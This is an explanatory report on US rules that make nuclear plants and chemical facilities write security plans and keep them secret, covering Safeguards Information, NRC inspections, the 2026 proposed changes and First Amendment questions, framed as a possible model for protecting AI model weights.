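# Mandatory Security Plans and Secrecy Rules at Nuclear Plants and Chemical Facilities, and Whether AI Law Could Copy Them

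## What kind of rule makes a company write a security plan and then keep it secret?

The operator of a nuclear power plant in the United States must write a physical security plan describing how it protects the plant, including its guards and alarms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear facilities, must approve the plan. The plan is not classified, and a private company writes it. Even so, an employee who shows a copy to a neighbor may have to pay a civil penalty, and commits a felony if she acts willfully, according to the NRC's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008). The obligation also applies to former employees. The neighbor has no right to see the plan, because the access rule, which FindLaw reproduces, ordinarily requires an FBI criminal history check and a "need to know", meaning that the person requires the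 specific information to do an authorized task.

From 2007 to July 28, 2023, a similar program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), covered chemical facilities that the Department of Homeland Security judged to be high-risk. The two programs offer a possible model for an artificial intelligence law that would require frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI models and meet the thresholds in a particular law) to write down how they guard their model weights and forbid them to reveal what they wrote. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief could copy and run them. Whether such a law could work depends on how the older programs operate, and its legality depends largely on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it.

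### Four duties that are easy to confuse

A legislature can impose any one of four duties without the others: to write a security plan, to submit it to the government, to publish it, or not to disclose it. Ordinary American law has examples of each, though people who discuss mandatory security plans often conflate the four.

Many employers must keep a written plan for fires and other workplace emergencies. Staff can read it, and no agency routinely collects it, so the employer's duty is essentially to write the plan. A taxpayer must fill in a return and also send it to the Internal Revenue Service, whose staff may not share it. The taxpayer can post her own return online, as candidates for office sometimes do. A company that sells shares to the public must publish its annual report by filing it with the Securities and Exchange Commission, where anyone can read it. A bank that reports a customer's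 suspicious transfer to the Treasury may not tell the customer about the report.

The nuclear and chemical programs both require companies to write a security plan, submit it to a regulator and keep it secret. Under the Department of Homeland Security's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007), a high-risk facility had to prepare a vulnerability assessment identifying its weak points, and then a site security plan setting out measures to address them. It submitted both to the department through an online system, and a company officer, or someone an officer designated, had to attest that they were accurate.

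The company must write and submit the plan, but the duty to keep it secret applies to many more people. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information* places that duty on any person who "produces, receives, or acquires" the protected nuclear details. Under that wording, the neighbor in the example must also keep them secret as soon as he receives the copy.

In the United States, submitting a security plan to a federal agency tends to lead to its publication, because the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, subject to listed exemptions. If Congress wants the agency to withhold the plan, it has to provide an exemption. But the exemption doesn't bind the company, which could still give its plan to a newspaper. Preventing that takes a separate rule for the company and its staff, and the nuclear and chemical programs are unusual in having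 one.

The company must also carry out the plan by hiring the guards and installing the alarms. This duty regulates conduct and raises few questions about speech. The distinction matters because a court could reject one duty and leave the rest alone. The chemical rules had a clause for a related case, under which the rest of the rules would stay in full effect if a court found that one part lacked proper authority.

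### Between public records and classified secrets

Federal information falls, very roughly, into three groups. Anyone can obtain ordinary records on request. Information is classified when an official decides, under a presidential order, that its release would damage national security, and only people with a security clearance may see it. (Nuclear weapons design has its own classified category, Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act created.) The third group, between these two, is a broad range of unclassified information that some law or rule still protects, and the government's general label for it is "controlled unclassified information". Four categories of it matter here.

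- Safeguards Information (SGI) consists of unclassified details of nuclear security, the physical security plan among them, that section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act forbids people to disclose without authorization.
- Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI) covers the assessments, plans and related records that facilities produced under CFATS.
- Sensitive Security Information covers security details in transport, such as an airport's screening procedures, and its rules reach airlines and airports as well as officials.
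- Protected Critical Infrastructure Information covers what companies voluntarily tell the Department of Homeland Security about the security of systems such as power grids and pipelines.

The rules for Protected Critical Infrastructure Information restrict the government and the people it shares the material with, so the company that supplied the information can still discuss its own weaknesses in public. The rules for Safeguards Information (SGI) and Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI) restrict the company itself. A nuclear operator cannot waive the secrecy of its security plan, whereas the owner of a trade secret can choose to publish it.

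Information about a single nuclear site can be public, withheld by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), or classed as Safeguards Information (SGI), which is unlawful for anyone to reveal without authorization. While the NRC was writing its 2008 rule, a commenter argued that the types and quantities of radioactive material listed on a license should sometimes count as SGI, because licenses are often public. The NRC replied that the limits on what a licensee may possess generally do not meet the definition, but that it may still withhold them where release would raise security concerns.

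In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed loosening its rules on handling SGI. The agency had stated in 2008 that SGI, although unclassified, is handled more like classified national security information than like personal or proprietary data. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) called the existing rules on electronic handling "very restrictive" and inconsistent with the information's unclassified status. The agency added that nuclear plants must defend against attackers who are not foreign states, which weakens the case for handling SGI like classified information. Licensees may currently store SGI only on a standalone computer. The proposal would let staff view it over a network if the system meets the government's existing security controls for controlled unclassified information. Staff could also discuss it over commercial encrypted voice systems without first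 getting NRC approval for the equipment.

The NRC made this proposal under a May 2025 presidential order to cut unnecessary burdens, so the change of tone reflects policy as well as a fresh look at the threat. The proposal concerns the cost of keeping security plans secret, not whether they should become public. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which tracks the agency's published schedule, gave January 12, 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

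### When the two programs began

The nuclear secrecy rule is much older than the chemical one. Under a 1954 provision of the Atomic Energy Act that is still in the U.S. Code, the Commission can restrict the spread of information only where that Act or another law gives it the power. Congress gave it such a power on June 30, 1980, by adding section 147, which directs the Commission to prohibit, by regulation or order, the unauthorized disclosure of a licensee's detailed security measures, including security plans. Anyone who breaks the regulations can face civil penalties, "whether or not a licensee".

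After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC sent new security orders to groups of licensees, which was quicker than rewriting its regulations. Some orders required nuclear power plants to protect more kinds of information. Others applied to businesses that had never handled SGI before, such as certain firms that manufacture or distribute items containing radioactive material. The agency also created a less strict category, Safeguards Information–Modified Handling, for material whose release would do less harm. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 then let the NRC require fingerprints from a broader class of people before they saw SGI. By then the published regulations no longer matched what the agency required, and the 2008 rule, which took effect in February 2009, updated them to match.

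Before late 2006 the federal government lacked authority over security at most chemical plants, according to the Department of Homeland Security's 2007 rule. The Environmental Protection Agency regulated the safety of chemical processes, workplace inspectors covered worker safety, and the Coast Guard handled security at some sites near water. Elsewhere the department relied on voluntary cooperation and grants. On October 4, 2006, the president signed the department's appropriations act for 2007. In section 550 of that act, Congress required security standards, vulnerability assessments and site security plans for high-risk chemical facilities, and gave the department power to shield those assessments and plans from public disclosure.

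Congress gave the department six months to write the regulations and excused it from the usual round of public comment. The department asked for comments anyway, in December 2006, and published its rule the following April. The nuclear program had taken decades to reach its present form, while the department set up a comparable chemical program, with its own secrecy category, in half a year. But section 550 was only a temporary authority. Congress replaced it in December 2014 with a fuller statute, the Protecting and Securing Chemical Facilities from Terrorist Attacks Act, which expired in July 2023 after several extensions. In August 2026, three years after the law expired, the Code of Federal Regulations still included the *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, with the definition of CVI and a clause that left sites under NRC security regulation out of the chemical program.

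### The First Amendment terms

The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech, including writing, and it protects companies as well as individuals. It applies when a statute or an agency imposes a duty of secrecy, as with SGI, but not when a private employer asks its staff to sign a confidentiality agreement. Courts have generally not read it as a right to obtain government records, so a FOIA exemption by itself rarely raises a First Amendment problem.

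*Compelled speech* is a legal duty to say, write or publish something. A city would be compelling speech if it made every shopkeeper hang a poster praising the mayor. A rule that makes a restaurant chain print calorie counts on its menus is a milder example, and courts treat some factual requirements of this kind less strictly than they would treat the poster.

A *prior restraint* is a government order or rule that stops speech before it happens, instead of punishing it afterward. A judge's order forbidding a newspaper to run a story about the mayor is a prior restraint, but a libel judgment against the paper after the story runs is not. The boundary can blur, because the threat of prison for publishing may keep a person just as quiet as a judge's order would. Courts still treat the difference as important, and they are most suspicious of orders against particular speakers and of schemes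 that make people ask an official for permission before speaking.

A *content-based rule* applies to speech because of its topic or message. For example, a town's ban on yard signs about elections is content-based if the town allows signs for garage sales, but a single size limit for all signs is not.

Courts normally apply *strict scrutiny* to content-based rules, which means a rule must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The town with the election-sign ban would probably lose, because tidy streets are a modest interest and a size limit on all signs would serve it without singling out politics. *Intermediate scrutiny* is easier to pass. It requires a rule to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A ban on amplified music in a park after ten at night would likely survive, since neighbors need sleep and bands can play earlier,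 but a ban at all hours might not. Rules that regulate conduct and not speech, such as a speed limit or an order to hire guards, usually face a much weaker test, which asks only whether the rule is a reasonable way to reach a legitimate goal.

More than one of these terms fits the rules for a nuclear plant. The duty to write the security plan is literally compelled speech, although the audience is a regulator and the subject is the company's own security. The duty to keep the plan secret looks content-based, because an employee may talk about other parts of the plant but not about its alarms. It also has some features of a prior restraint, because it forbids disclosure in advance and lets officials authorize exceptions. Congress seems to have foreseen part of this problem. Section 147 requires the NRC to apply only "the minimum restrictions needed" to protect the public or the common defense,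 which is close to the narrow tailoring that strict scrutiny requires. A court would still have to decide whether the regulations meet that standard.

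## What must a nuclear plant's security plan contain, and how does the government check it?

Under 10 CFR 50.34 (title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 50.34), a company applying for a license to run a reactor must send the NRC a physical security plan and a safeguards contingency plan, which sets out how the plant will respond to an attack. It must also write a cybersecurity plan and a training and qualification plan for its guards. The main reactor security rule, 10 CFR 73.55, published in the eCFR as *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, requires a new plant to have its security program running before nuclear fuel enters the fenced part of the site.

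A licensee (the company that holds the license) must write plans that account for the conditions at its site, so copying the rule into them is not enough. A plant on a river has to consider boats. One with a railway line into its fenced area must install a derailer, remove a section of track or restrict access to the sidings.

### The attack that the guards must defeat

All reactor licensees prepare for the same hypothetical attackers, whom the NRC describes in the design basis threat. The public version, in the eCFR's *Purpose and scope* (10 CFR 73.1), describes well-trained people who are willing to kill or be killed and know which equipment to attack. They may carry automatic weapons with silencers, and explosives for breaking in. They may arrive in one group or several, by land or water, and have help from an employee who disables the alarms or joins the fighting. The description also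 includes vehicle bombs, boat bombs and cyber attacks.

The NRC keeps the number of attackers and the weight of explosives from the public, so an outsider can learn what kind of attack a plant must stop but not how big an attack.

The design basis threat has been in the regulations since 1979, according to the NRC, which revises it as threats change. On April 29, 2003, the agency ordered plants to prepare for a revised version, and licensees rewrote their plans. The NRC finished approving the new plans on October 29, 2004, according to its *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009). It later added similar requirements to the general regulations through its *Design Basis Threat* rule.

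A plant must at all times be able to "detect, assess, interdict, and neutralize" an attack by this force, to prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of the spent fuel. This means the guards must notice the intruders, work out what they are doing, get in their way and stop them.

To plan its defense, the licensee identifies its target sets, which are groups of equipment or operator actions whose combined loss would probably lead to core damage or spent fuel sabotage. In a simplified example, either of two pumps can keep a reactor cool. Attackers would have to destroy both, so the pair forms a target set, and guards can defeat the attack by protecting one pump. The licensee must consider cyber attacks when identifying target sets, record how it identified them, and check whether later equipment changes alter them.

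### Barriers, alarms and at least ten armed responders

The physical security plan describes defenses in layers. The outermost layer is land that the company controls. Inside it, a guarded perimeter encloses the protected area, which contains locked vital areas, so an intruder must normally pass at least two physical barriers to reach vital equipment. The control room and the spent fuel pool always count as vital areas. Vehicle barriers must be far enough away that the vehicle bomb in the design basis threat could not cause core damage.

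Perimeter sensors must detect an attempted break-in before the intruder gets through, and alarms must sound in two stations staffed around the clock. No single act within the design basis threat may disable both stations. To guard against insiders, an operator in one station must not be able to switch off a sensor unless the operator in the other knows and agrees.

The licensee works out how many armed responders it needs to defeat the design basis threat and writes that number, which must be at least ten, into its plans. These responders must stay inside the protected area at all times and may not take on other work that could interfere with their response. Other armed officers may reinforce them. The ten-responder minimum is one of the few figures about a plant's defenders that the public can read, because each plant's actual number is in its protected plans.

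The training plan follows appendix B to part 73, which has a separate section for power reactors, according to FindLaw. That section currently requires 40 hours of on-the-job training, written examinations and set courses of fire. Guards take part in four tactical drills a year, and each member of each shift must also join a full mock attack once a year.

The contingency plan, which follows appendix C, sets out in advance how guards should judge a threat when an alarm sounds, where and how quickly they should move, and when they should call the police. As far as practicable, the licensee must also keep up-to-date agreements with local police that include estimated police response times.

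For the cybersecurity plan, 10 CFR 73.54 requires the licensee to protect the digital systems used for safety, security and emergency preparedness against cyber attacks up to the design basis threat. The detailed controls are in guidance documents rather than the rule, and the licensee can choose which document to use. One widely used document was written by the industry.

### How the plan becomes binding

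Once the NRC approves the security plans a company has written, the company's operating license requires it to carry out everything in them. If the company doesn't staff a guard post described in the plans, it has violated its license, and the NRC can fine it even if no regulation mentions that post. The company can write and revise the detailed procedures for carrying out the plans without NRC approval, although inspectors may read them.

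Plans change often, and the NRC does not approve every change beforehand. Under 10 CFR 50.54(p), a licensee must get a license amendment before making a change that would decrease the plan's effectiveness. It can make any other change on its own, provided that it sends the NRC a description within two months and keeps a record for three years. The licensee first judges for itself whether a change would decrease effectiveness. For example, a company that wants to replace a foot patrol with cameras can do so immediately if it concludes that the plan would be no weaker, but it may have to defend that conclusion later.

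A licensee that wants to depart from a specific requirement of 73.55 must submit a technical analysis showing that its substitute gives at least equal protection, and must get approval before using it.

### Inspections and mock attacks

Licensees check their own security programs first. At least every 24 months, people independent of the program's managers must review each part of it and report to the plant manager and to someone higher in the company. Licensees record problems in the plant's ordinary system for tracking repairs, leaving out Safeguards Information (SGI).

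The NRC also has inspectors stationed at each plant, who watch daily security, and sends specialists from its regional offices. In recent years they have carried out 11 security inspection procedures, each every one to three years, on subjects such as access control, guard training and changes to security plans, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026).

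The most demanding test is a mock attack, which the NRC calls a force-on-force exercise. The agency has run these exercises since 1991, and Congress later required them at least once every three years. A team of mock attackers, using weapons that fire laser signals instead of bullets, tries to reach and "destroy" a complete target set. The plant's guards try to stop them while a separate shift provides the plant's actual security. Controllers follow both sides and decide, for example, whether a simulated explosive charge would have disabled a pump.

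Before each exercise, planners choose a scenario within the design basis threat. The choice can change the result, since a defense that holds against a team at the main gate may fail against one that arrives by water with an insider's help. Inspectors have labeled the outcome "effective", "ineffective" or "indeterminate". The plant must correct the weaknesses an exercise exposes.

### Fixed requirements and required results

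Security rules can be prescriptive or performance-based. A prescriptive rule specifies the measures a plant must take, such as lighting the strip beside the perimeter fence to at least 0.2 foot-candles. A performance-based rule specifies the result, such as being able to detect and assess an intruder at all times, and lets the licensee choose how to achieve it, for example with lights or thermal cameras.

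An inspector with a light meter can check the prescriptive rule in minutes, but a plant could satisfy it and still have a poor defense. The performance-based rule addresses the quality of the defense more directly and lets a plant adopt better equipment, but checking it takes more skill because someone has to judge whether the whole arrangement would work. Section 73.55 combines the two. A plant must be able to defeat the design basis threat and have at least ten responders, even if it could show that eight would be enough.

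In 2026 the NRC moved toward performance-based security regulation. President Trump's Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, had directed the agency to make its reactor security rules "responsive to credible risks" and less burdensome. The pressure came from both parties. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in 2024, had already directed the NRC to make its inspections more efficient.

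The agency changed its rules for new reactors first, publishing part 53, an optional licensing route, on March 30, 2026. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) described it as less prescriptive than the existing routes, which remain available. An applicant under part 53 can follow 73.55 or a newer security rule, 10 CFR 73.100, designed to suit many kinds of reactor. The NRC reasons that engineers built the existing plants without planning for security, so guards and fences had to make up for it, whereas a new design can place vital equipment where attackers would struggle to reach it. In ANS's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, Chairman Ho K. Nieh defended part 53 as a way to remove "friction in legacy frameworks".

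On April 3, the Commission voted for a security inspection program that uses about half the resources of the earlier one. Inspectors are to assess a plant's overall security performance instead of checking a list of separate requirements, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). Staff had recommended folding eight of the 11 procedures into two and inspecting cybersecurity every three years instead of every two. They had also proposed combining the mock attacks into one inspection with two exercises every three years, which would cut the time spent on them from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170.

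Staff also wanted to drop the three outcome labels, which they thought encouraged a win-or-lose mentality, so that plants could concentrate on correcting weaknesses. But a member of Congress can understand "ineffective" without seeing the secret details, while a list of corrected weaknesses is much harder to interpret.

The Commission also approved a larger role for licensees in writing the attack scenarios, subject to NRC review. This may well save time, because plant staff know their own sites best. But it also lets companies draft their own tests, so the difficulty of each exercise will depend on what the NRC's reviewers require.

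### The June 2026 proposal

The looser rules for handling SGI are part of a proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements*, which the NRC published on June 26, 2026. The proposal also covers drug testing and spent fuel storage, and *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (Nuclear News, 2026) suggests calling it an "omnibus." The table lists some of the proposed changes to physical security at reactors.

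| Subject | Present rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Armed responders | At least ten | As many as the licensee determines it needs |
| Lighting | At least 0.2 foot-candles in certain outdoor areas | Any technology that lets guards detect and assess intruders at all times |
| Clear zone beside the perimeter | Compulsory | Optional |
| Tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each guard's part in a full mock attack | Once a year | Once every three years |
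| On-the-job training | 40 hours | As many hours as the licensee considers appropriate |
| Review of the security program | At least every 24 months | At intervals that depend on risk |

Many of the deleted details would remain in guidance as one acceptable way to comply. Each plant would still have to stage its own full mock attack at least once a year. The proposal would also change the standard of protection from "high assurance" to "reasonable assurance". The Commission decided in 2016 that the two mean the same in practice, so this change may matter less than it appears to.

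A change to the basic objective could matter more. Licensees must now prevent significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage. Those that chose the new objective would instead have to prevent a release of radiation above the dose limits already used in designing for reactor accidents. A plant would be exempt from most of 73.55 if it could show, without counting on guards, alarms or operators, that no attack within the design basis threat would exceed those limits. The NRC expects the new alternatives to suit mainly reactors that use a coolant other than ordinary water and have security built into the design.

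The NRC estimated that the whole package would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how heavily it discounts future savings. Nearly all of the savings would go to the industry, and the agency would save $3.4 million to $6.7 million.

In the NRC's press release (2026), Nieh said the existing rules "reflected the threats and technologies of the past". The agency argued in its proposal that modern sensors outperform a person looking across a lit strip of ground, and that fewer drills are enough because guard training programs are mature. Plants that comply with the current rule could keep their programs unchanged.

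Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, called the proposal a return to the "dangerous complacency" of earlier years. In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), he argued that the proposal's clear aim was to let owners spend less on security. The NRC's own estimate also shows that owners would save money, but it doesn't show whether the canceled spending was providing any protection.

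He also objected that guards would no longer have to prevent attacks that release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The dose figures support this objection, since the accident limit is 25 rem for a person at the site boundary over two hours, while the NRC has put the highest possible dose at the Three Mile Island boundary below 0.1 rem. An attack that melted part of a core while the containment building held in most of the radiation would violate the present objective but could meet the new one. The NRC answers that existing plants would comply by continuing to prevent core damage, but those plants could also choose the new objective.

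Lyman's other main complaint is that the proposal would let a plant rely partly or wholly on local police or other outside forces. He argued that they have competing duties, could arrive late and lack the training to fight modern terrorists. A plant would need the Commission's approval before relying on them entirely, but not before relying on them partly. UCS did not mention the approval requirement in its statement. It did welcome tighter protection for high-assay low-enriched uranium, a fuel for some new reactors that is more useful to a bomb maker than ordinary reactor fuel.

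The timing of the checks is also a problem. New applicants would still have to persuade the NRC that their measures work before it approved their plans. An existing plant, however, could rewrite its plans through the 50.54(p) process, and the NRC would verify the new measures by inspection after the plant had made the change. The agency would therefore depend more on inspectors' judgment just as it halves the resources for security inspection. It is also losing experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

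The security proposal had not become a final rule by late November 2026. Comments closed on July 27, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, and the final version, expected in January, could still differ. The NRC dropped two of the changes it had proposed when it published another rule under the same executive order on November 3, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Until a final security rule takes effect, the minimum of ten armed responders still applies.

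## What is Safeguards Information, and who is forbidden to disclose it?

A nuclear plant's security plan is secret because of section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act (42 USC 2167). In that section, Congress ordered the NRC to write the ban on disclosure and limited what the agency could cover. The details are in the NRC's regulations, mainly 10 CFR 73.21 to 73.23.

### What Congress told the NRC to protect

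The NRC must invite public comment before it issues a regulation under section 147, but not before it issues an order.

SGI is information that "specifically identifies" the "detailed" protective measures of a licensee, or of a company applying for a license. A remark that nuclear plants have guards identifies nobody's measures, and a remark that one particular plant has guards gives no detail. Congress then listed the subjects:

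- For special nuclear material (plutonium and certain kinds of uranium, including enriched uranium), the section covers security measures and also the procedures for controlling the material and keeping account of it.
- For source material (chiefly natural uranium and thorium) and byproduct material (such as the radioactive cobalt that reactors produce for hospitals), it covers security measures only.
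- For plant equipment that is vital to safety, it covers the measures that protect the equipment and the equipment's location.

Small amounts of nuclear material fall outside the section, because the NRC must first judge a quantity significant to public safety or national defense.

The agency must also determine that disclosure "could reasonably be expected" to seriously damage public safety or national defense by making it significantly more likely that someone will steal or divert nuclear material or sabotage a facility. The theft and sabotage requirement is the main limit on what qualifies. A document does not qualify just because its release would embarrass a company, cost it money or turn a town against a new reactor.

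The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made its finding of harm once, in its 2006 proposal, for every category of information in the rule, rather than page by page. It is therefore unclear whether a person accused of revealing a guard schedule could defend herself by showing that that particular schedule was useless to an attacker. She could at least try, because the agency also wrote in 2006 that information is Safeguards Information by definition only if it meets the harm test.

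Congress told the NRC to apply only the minimum restrictions, and it requires a report whenever the NRC issues a regulation or order under section 147. The report must identify the type of information, justify the finding of harm, and explain, with alternatives, why the restrictions are the minimum. The statute doesn't let Congress veto the restrictions at that point, and it sets no consequence for an inadequate report. When critics complained in 2005 that the draft rule went beyond the minimum, the NRC replied that marking documents lets people recognize SGI, that locks keep others out, and that limits on electronic transmission prevent interception. These reasons show that each restriction is useful, but not that a lighter one would be inadequate.

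Section 147 does not let the NRC prohibit disclosure of the routes and quantities of shipments of source material, byproduct material, high-level waste or used reactor fuel, so a town can learn that used fuel passes through it. The NRC does protect the schedule of a specific shipment until ten days after the last shipment in its series. In 2005 a commenter argued that the NRC's draft narrowed what Congress had guaranteed. The agency moved its wording closer to the statute but kept schedules secret, reasoning that they reveal a shipment's timing and security as well as its route.

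The NRC also may not use section 147 to withhold information from the authorized committees of Congress. The statute does not give individual members the same guarantee, but the NRC has waived fingerprinting for members who request SGI for oversight.

Finally, a court can review the NRC's decision that section 147 applies, using the procedure for FOIA lawsuits. That procedure lets a judge order the agency to release a record it has refused to give a requester, but it is of little help to someone who already has the document and wants to know whether she may publish it.

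### Who may see it

Anyone who holds SGI must do more than refrain from disclosing it. Under 10 CFR 73.21, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, the holder must "establish, implement, and maintain an information protection system". The rule presumes that the ordinary procedures of police forces are good enough. The drafters evidently had companies in mind, but they made no exception for a private person who finds a security plan by chance.

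Section 73.22 contains the rules for power reactors. A person who wants access to Safeguards Information must have a need to know, an FBI check, which requires fingerprints, and a background check showing that she is trustworthy and reliable. The background check covers at least her criminal history, identity, employment, education and personal references.

Whoever holds the information usually decides whether an applicant qualifies to see it. For example, a plant that wants to show its alarm drawings to a repair contractor vets the contractor itself. The NRC refused to ease the process for people who need to see the information only once, so a vendor who visits once a year goes through the same process as a security manager.

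Certain officials, including police and emergency planners, some state inspectors and certain representatives of foreign governments, are exempt from the fingerprinting and background check because of their jobs, but they must still show a need to know. Union representatives have no such exemption. In 2005 a commenter asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recognize that people handling a worker's grievance need to know the relevant Safeguards Information. The NRC declined to presume this but said it could grant access in a particular case.

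Someone who challenges a plant's license before the NRC can also ask for SGI. She must show that she needs the information to argue a specific point in the case and that she or her expert can use it effectively. The NRC's staff often decides whether she has shown this, but sometimes the company she is opposing does, if it created the document and the staff has no copy. If she disputes the answer, the officer presiding over the case decides.

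### How to keep it

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's text of 73.22 sets detailed rules for handling SGI. A holder who leaves it unattended must lock it in a security container that does not indicate its contents. She must mark the top and bottom of every page. The first page must name the person who decided that the document was SGI, with the date and a warning about civil and criminal sanctions. She can send it by ordinary first-class mail if she seals it in two envelopes and writes "Safeguards Information" only on the inner one. To destroy it, she can shred it into mixed pieces no wider than a quarter of an inch.

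The name on the first page is often that of a company employee, since licensees write most of these documents. This differs greatly from classified information, where the decision starts with a government official. The employee could be penalized if SGI gets out but, as the rule's critics pointed out, faces no comparable penalty for marking a document unnecessarily. The NRC conceded in 2006 that people tend to "err on the safe side" and said it might act if that became a problem in practice.

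A document stays SGI until it no longer meets the criteria, and there is no general expiry date. The 2006 draft would have required holders to review documents every ten years, but the current rule does not. A holder who thinks a document no longer qualifies must consult the NRC or whoever first marked it.

The less strict grade, Safeguards Information–Modified Handling, has its own rules in 73.23. It now applies to non-power reactors, such as those at universities, that hold certain smaller or less dangerous quantities of special nuclear material. The main differences are that documents carry a different label and can be stored in a locked file drawer. Anyone who wants to see them must still have a background check and a need to know, and the same penalties apply. A company that holds both grades can treat everything under the stricter rules if it finds that simpler.

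### Five sentences about a plant

The long list of protected information in 73.22 begins with "such as", so it is not complete. It includes the whole security plan, alarm layouts, patrol routes, lock combinations and the detailed description of the attackers in the design basis threat.

| Sentence | SGI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "From the county road you can see a double fence and a row of cameras." | No | Drawings and alarm layouts count only if the public can't easily discern the features |
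| "Fourteen armed responders work at night, and the county police need 25 minutes to get there." | Yes | The rule covers the size of response forces and their arrival times |
| "Next year ten casks of used fuel will leave by rail through the state capital." | No | Section 147 keeps routes and quantities open |
| "Inspectors found a dead spot in the perimeter alarm last spring, and the company has fixed it." | Perhaps | The NRC decides case by case whether to release corrected weaknesses |
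| "Guards on the night shift keep falling asleep." | Unclear | It describes a weakness, but not in the kind of document that the rule lists |

Small details change the answers. The rail sentence becomes SGI if the writer includes the departure date. The alarm sentence would be SGI if the dead spot were still there and she had taken the information from an inspection report. Once the company repairs the dead spot, the NRC considers whether other plants with similar equipment may have the same fault, and whether several such reports together would show a pattern.

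The sentence about the guards is the hardest case, and the kind the public would most want to read. The rule protects information about uncorrected weaknesses when it appears in inspection reports, audits, evaluations or investigations, and a guard's own complaint is none of these. But a broader item covers "other information" revealing site-specific details, if disclosure would significantly raise the chance of theft or sabotage. A guard who names the post and the hour also comes close to revealing a patrol schedule. The NRC wrote in 2006 that it did not intend to discourage people from raising concerns with their employer or the agency, but it did not mention raising them with a newspaper.

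### Fines, prison and the Indian Point letter

Two other sections of the Atomic Energy Act set the penalties for violating section 147. Section 234 lets the NRC impose a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation, a cap the agency adjusts for inflation. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The NRC doesn't have to show that the person acted willfully, so a careless employee can be liable.

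Section 223 makes a willful violation a crime, with up to two years in prison and a fine of $5,000, though general sentencing law now allows larger fines for felonies. If the offender intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, the maximum prison term rises to 20 years. The NRC's first draft described the criminal penalties loosely. After a commenter objected, the agency clarified in 2006 that they apply only to willful violations.

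These penalties can affect an outsider even when the NRC fines nobody. On September 11, 2003, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington, wrote to the NRC's chairman questioning whether the agency was properly testing the defenses at Indian Point, a nuclear plant north of New York City. POGO made the letter public, and the NRC asked it to stop distributing the letter on the grounds that it contained SGI. By POGO's account, when it asked which passages the agency meant, the NRC replied that it had no obligation to identify them and threatened civil and criminal sanctions if POGO continued distributing the letter.

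POGO hired a lawyer and threatened to sue. The agency then agreed to point out the passages, and senior officials withdrew some of the claims. POGO went back to criticizing security at Indian Point without them.

All of this comes from POGO, whose two accounts differ. In formal comments to the NRC in 2005, the group complained that "some" of the information did not need protection, which implies that some of it did. In an article the same month, the group's Danielle Brian claimed that nothing in the letter was sensitive. The first account seems more likely, since the group agreed to leave passages out. The agency may also have had a practical reason for its first refusal, because pointing to a sensitive sentence confirms that it is accurate. Still, a speaker who doesn't know which of her sentences are illegal has to withdraw all of them to be safe.

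### The fight over the rule, 2005 to 2008

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was already rewriting its Safeguards Information rules when POGO sent those comments. It had published the first draft of what became the 2008 rule on February 11, 2005. The NRC received 25 comment letters on the draft, plus 622 nearly identical ones from members of the public. Eleven of the 25 came from utilities or industry groups and four from public interest or watchdog groups.

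POGO accepted that some secrecy was necessary, and said that soon after the 2001 attacks it had urged the Department of Energy to take detailed maps of nuclear weapons sites off its website. But it objected that the SGI system lacked the checks found in other secrecy systems. It wanted the NRC to designate the officials who could withhold SGI, have someone oversee them, and let people appeal within the agency, as FOIA does. It also argued that the penalties would deter useful discussion both inside and outside the industry. The Reporters Committee's *environmental journalists protest information safeguarding rule* (2005) reported that the Society of Environmental Journalists also complained that the proposal lacked the controls built into the classification system. Public Citizen (2005), a consumer group, asked the NRC to withdraw the proposal and suggested that its breadth might be illegal.

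The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2005), an antinuclear group, reviewed the draft provision by provision. It was most concerned about a clause that would have protected "engineering and safety analyses" and emergency planning procedures. The group argued that a company could use this clause to hide an unrealistic estimate of evacuation time or a shortage of hospital staff trained to treat radiation victims. It also objected to the power to add "other information" later by order.

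Much of the group's evidence was about other kinds of withholding. It described how the NRC had twice shut its online document library for security reviews and had delayed an unclassified version of a National Academy of Sciences study on stored fuel. These episodes may show that the agency was inclined to secrecy, but not that the SGI rule was the cause. The group's objection to the emergency planning clause didn't depend on them, and industry commenters disliked the clause too, because they would have had to vet local officials before discussing emergency plans with them.

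The NRC changed it. In the 2006 version "emergency planning procedures" became "security-related procedures", and analyses counted only if they revealed site-specific details. The agency made several other concessions:

- It exempted features that the public can easily see, as industry commenters had asked.
- It restored a provision for releasing information about corrected weaknesses, though not automatically.
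- It limited the power to add "other information" to matters within the scope of section 147.
- It made clear that the rule would not cover records about access to a site, after a commenter warned that secrecy could harm workers in employment disputes.

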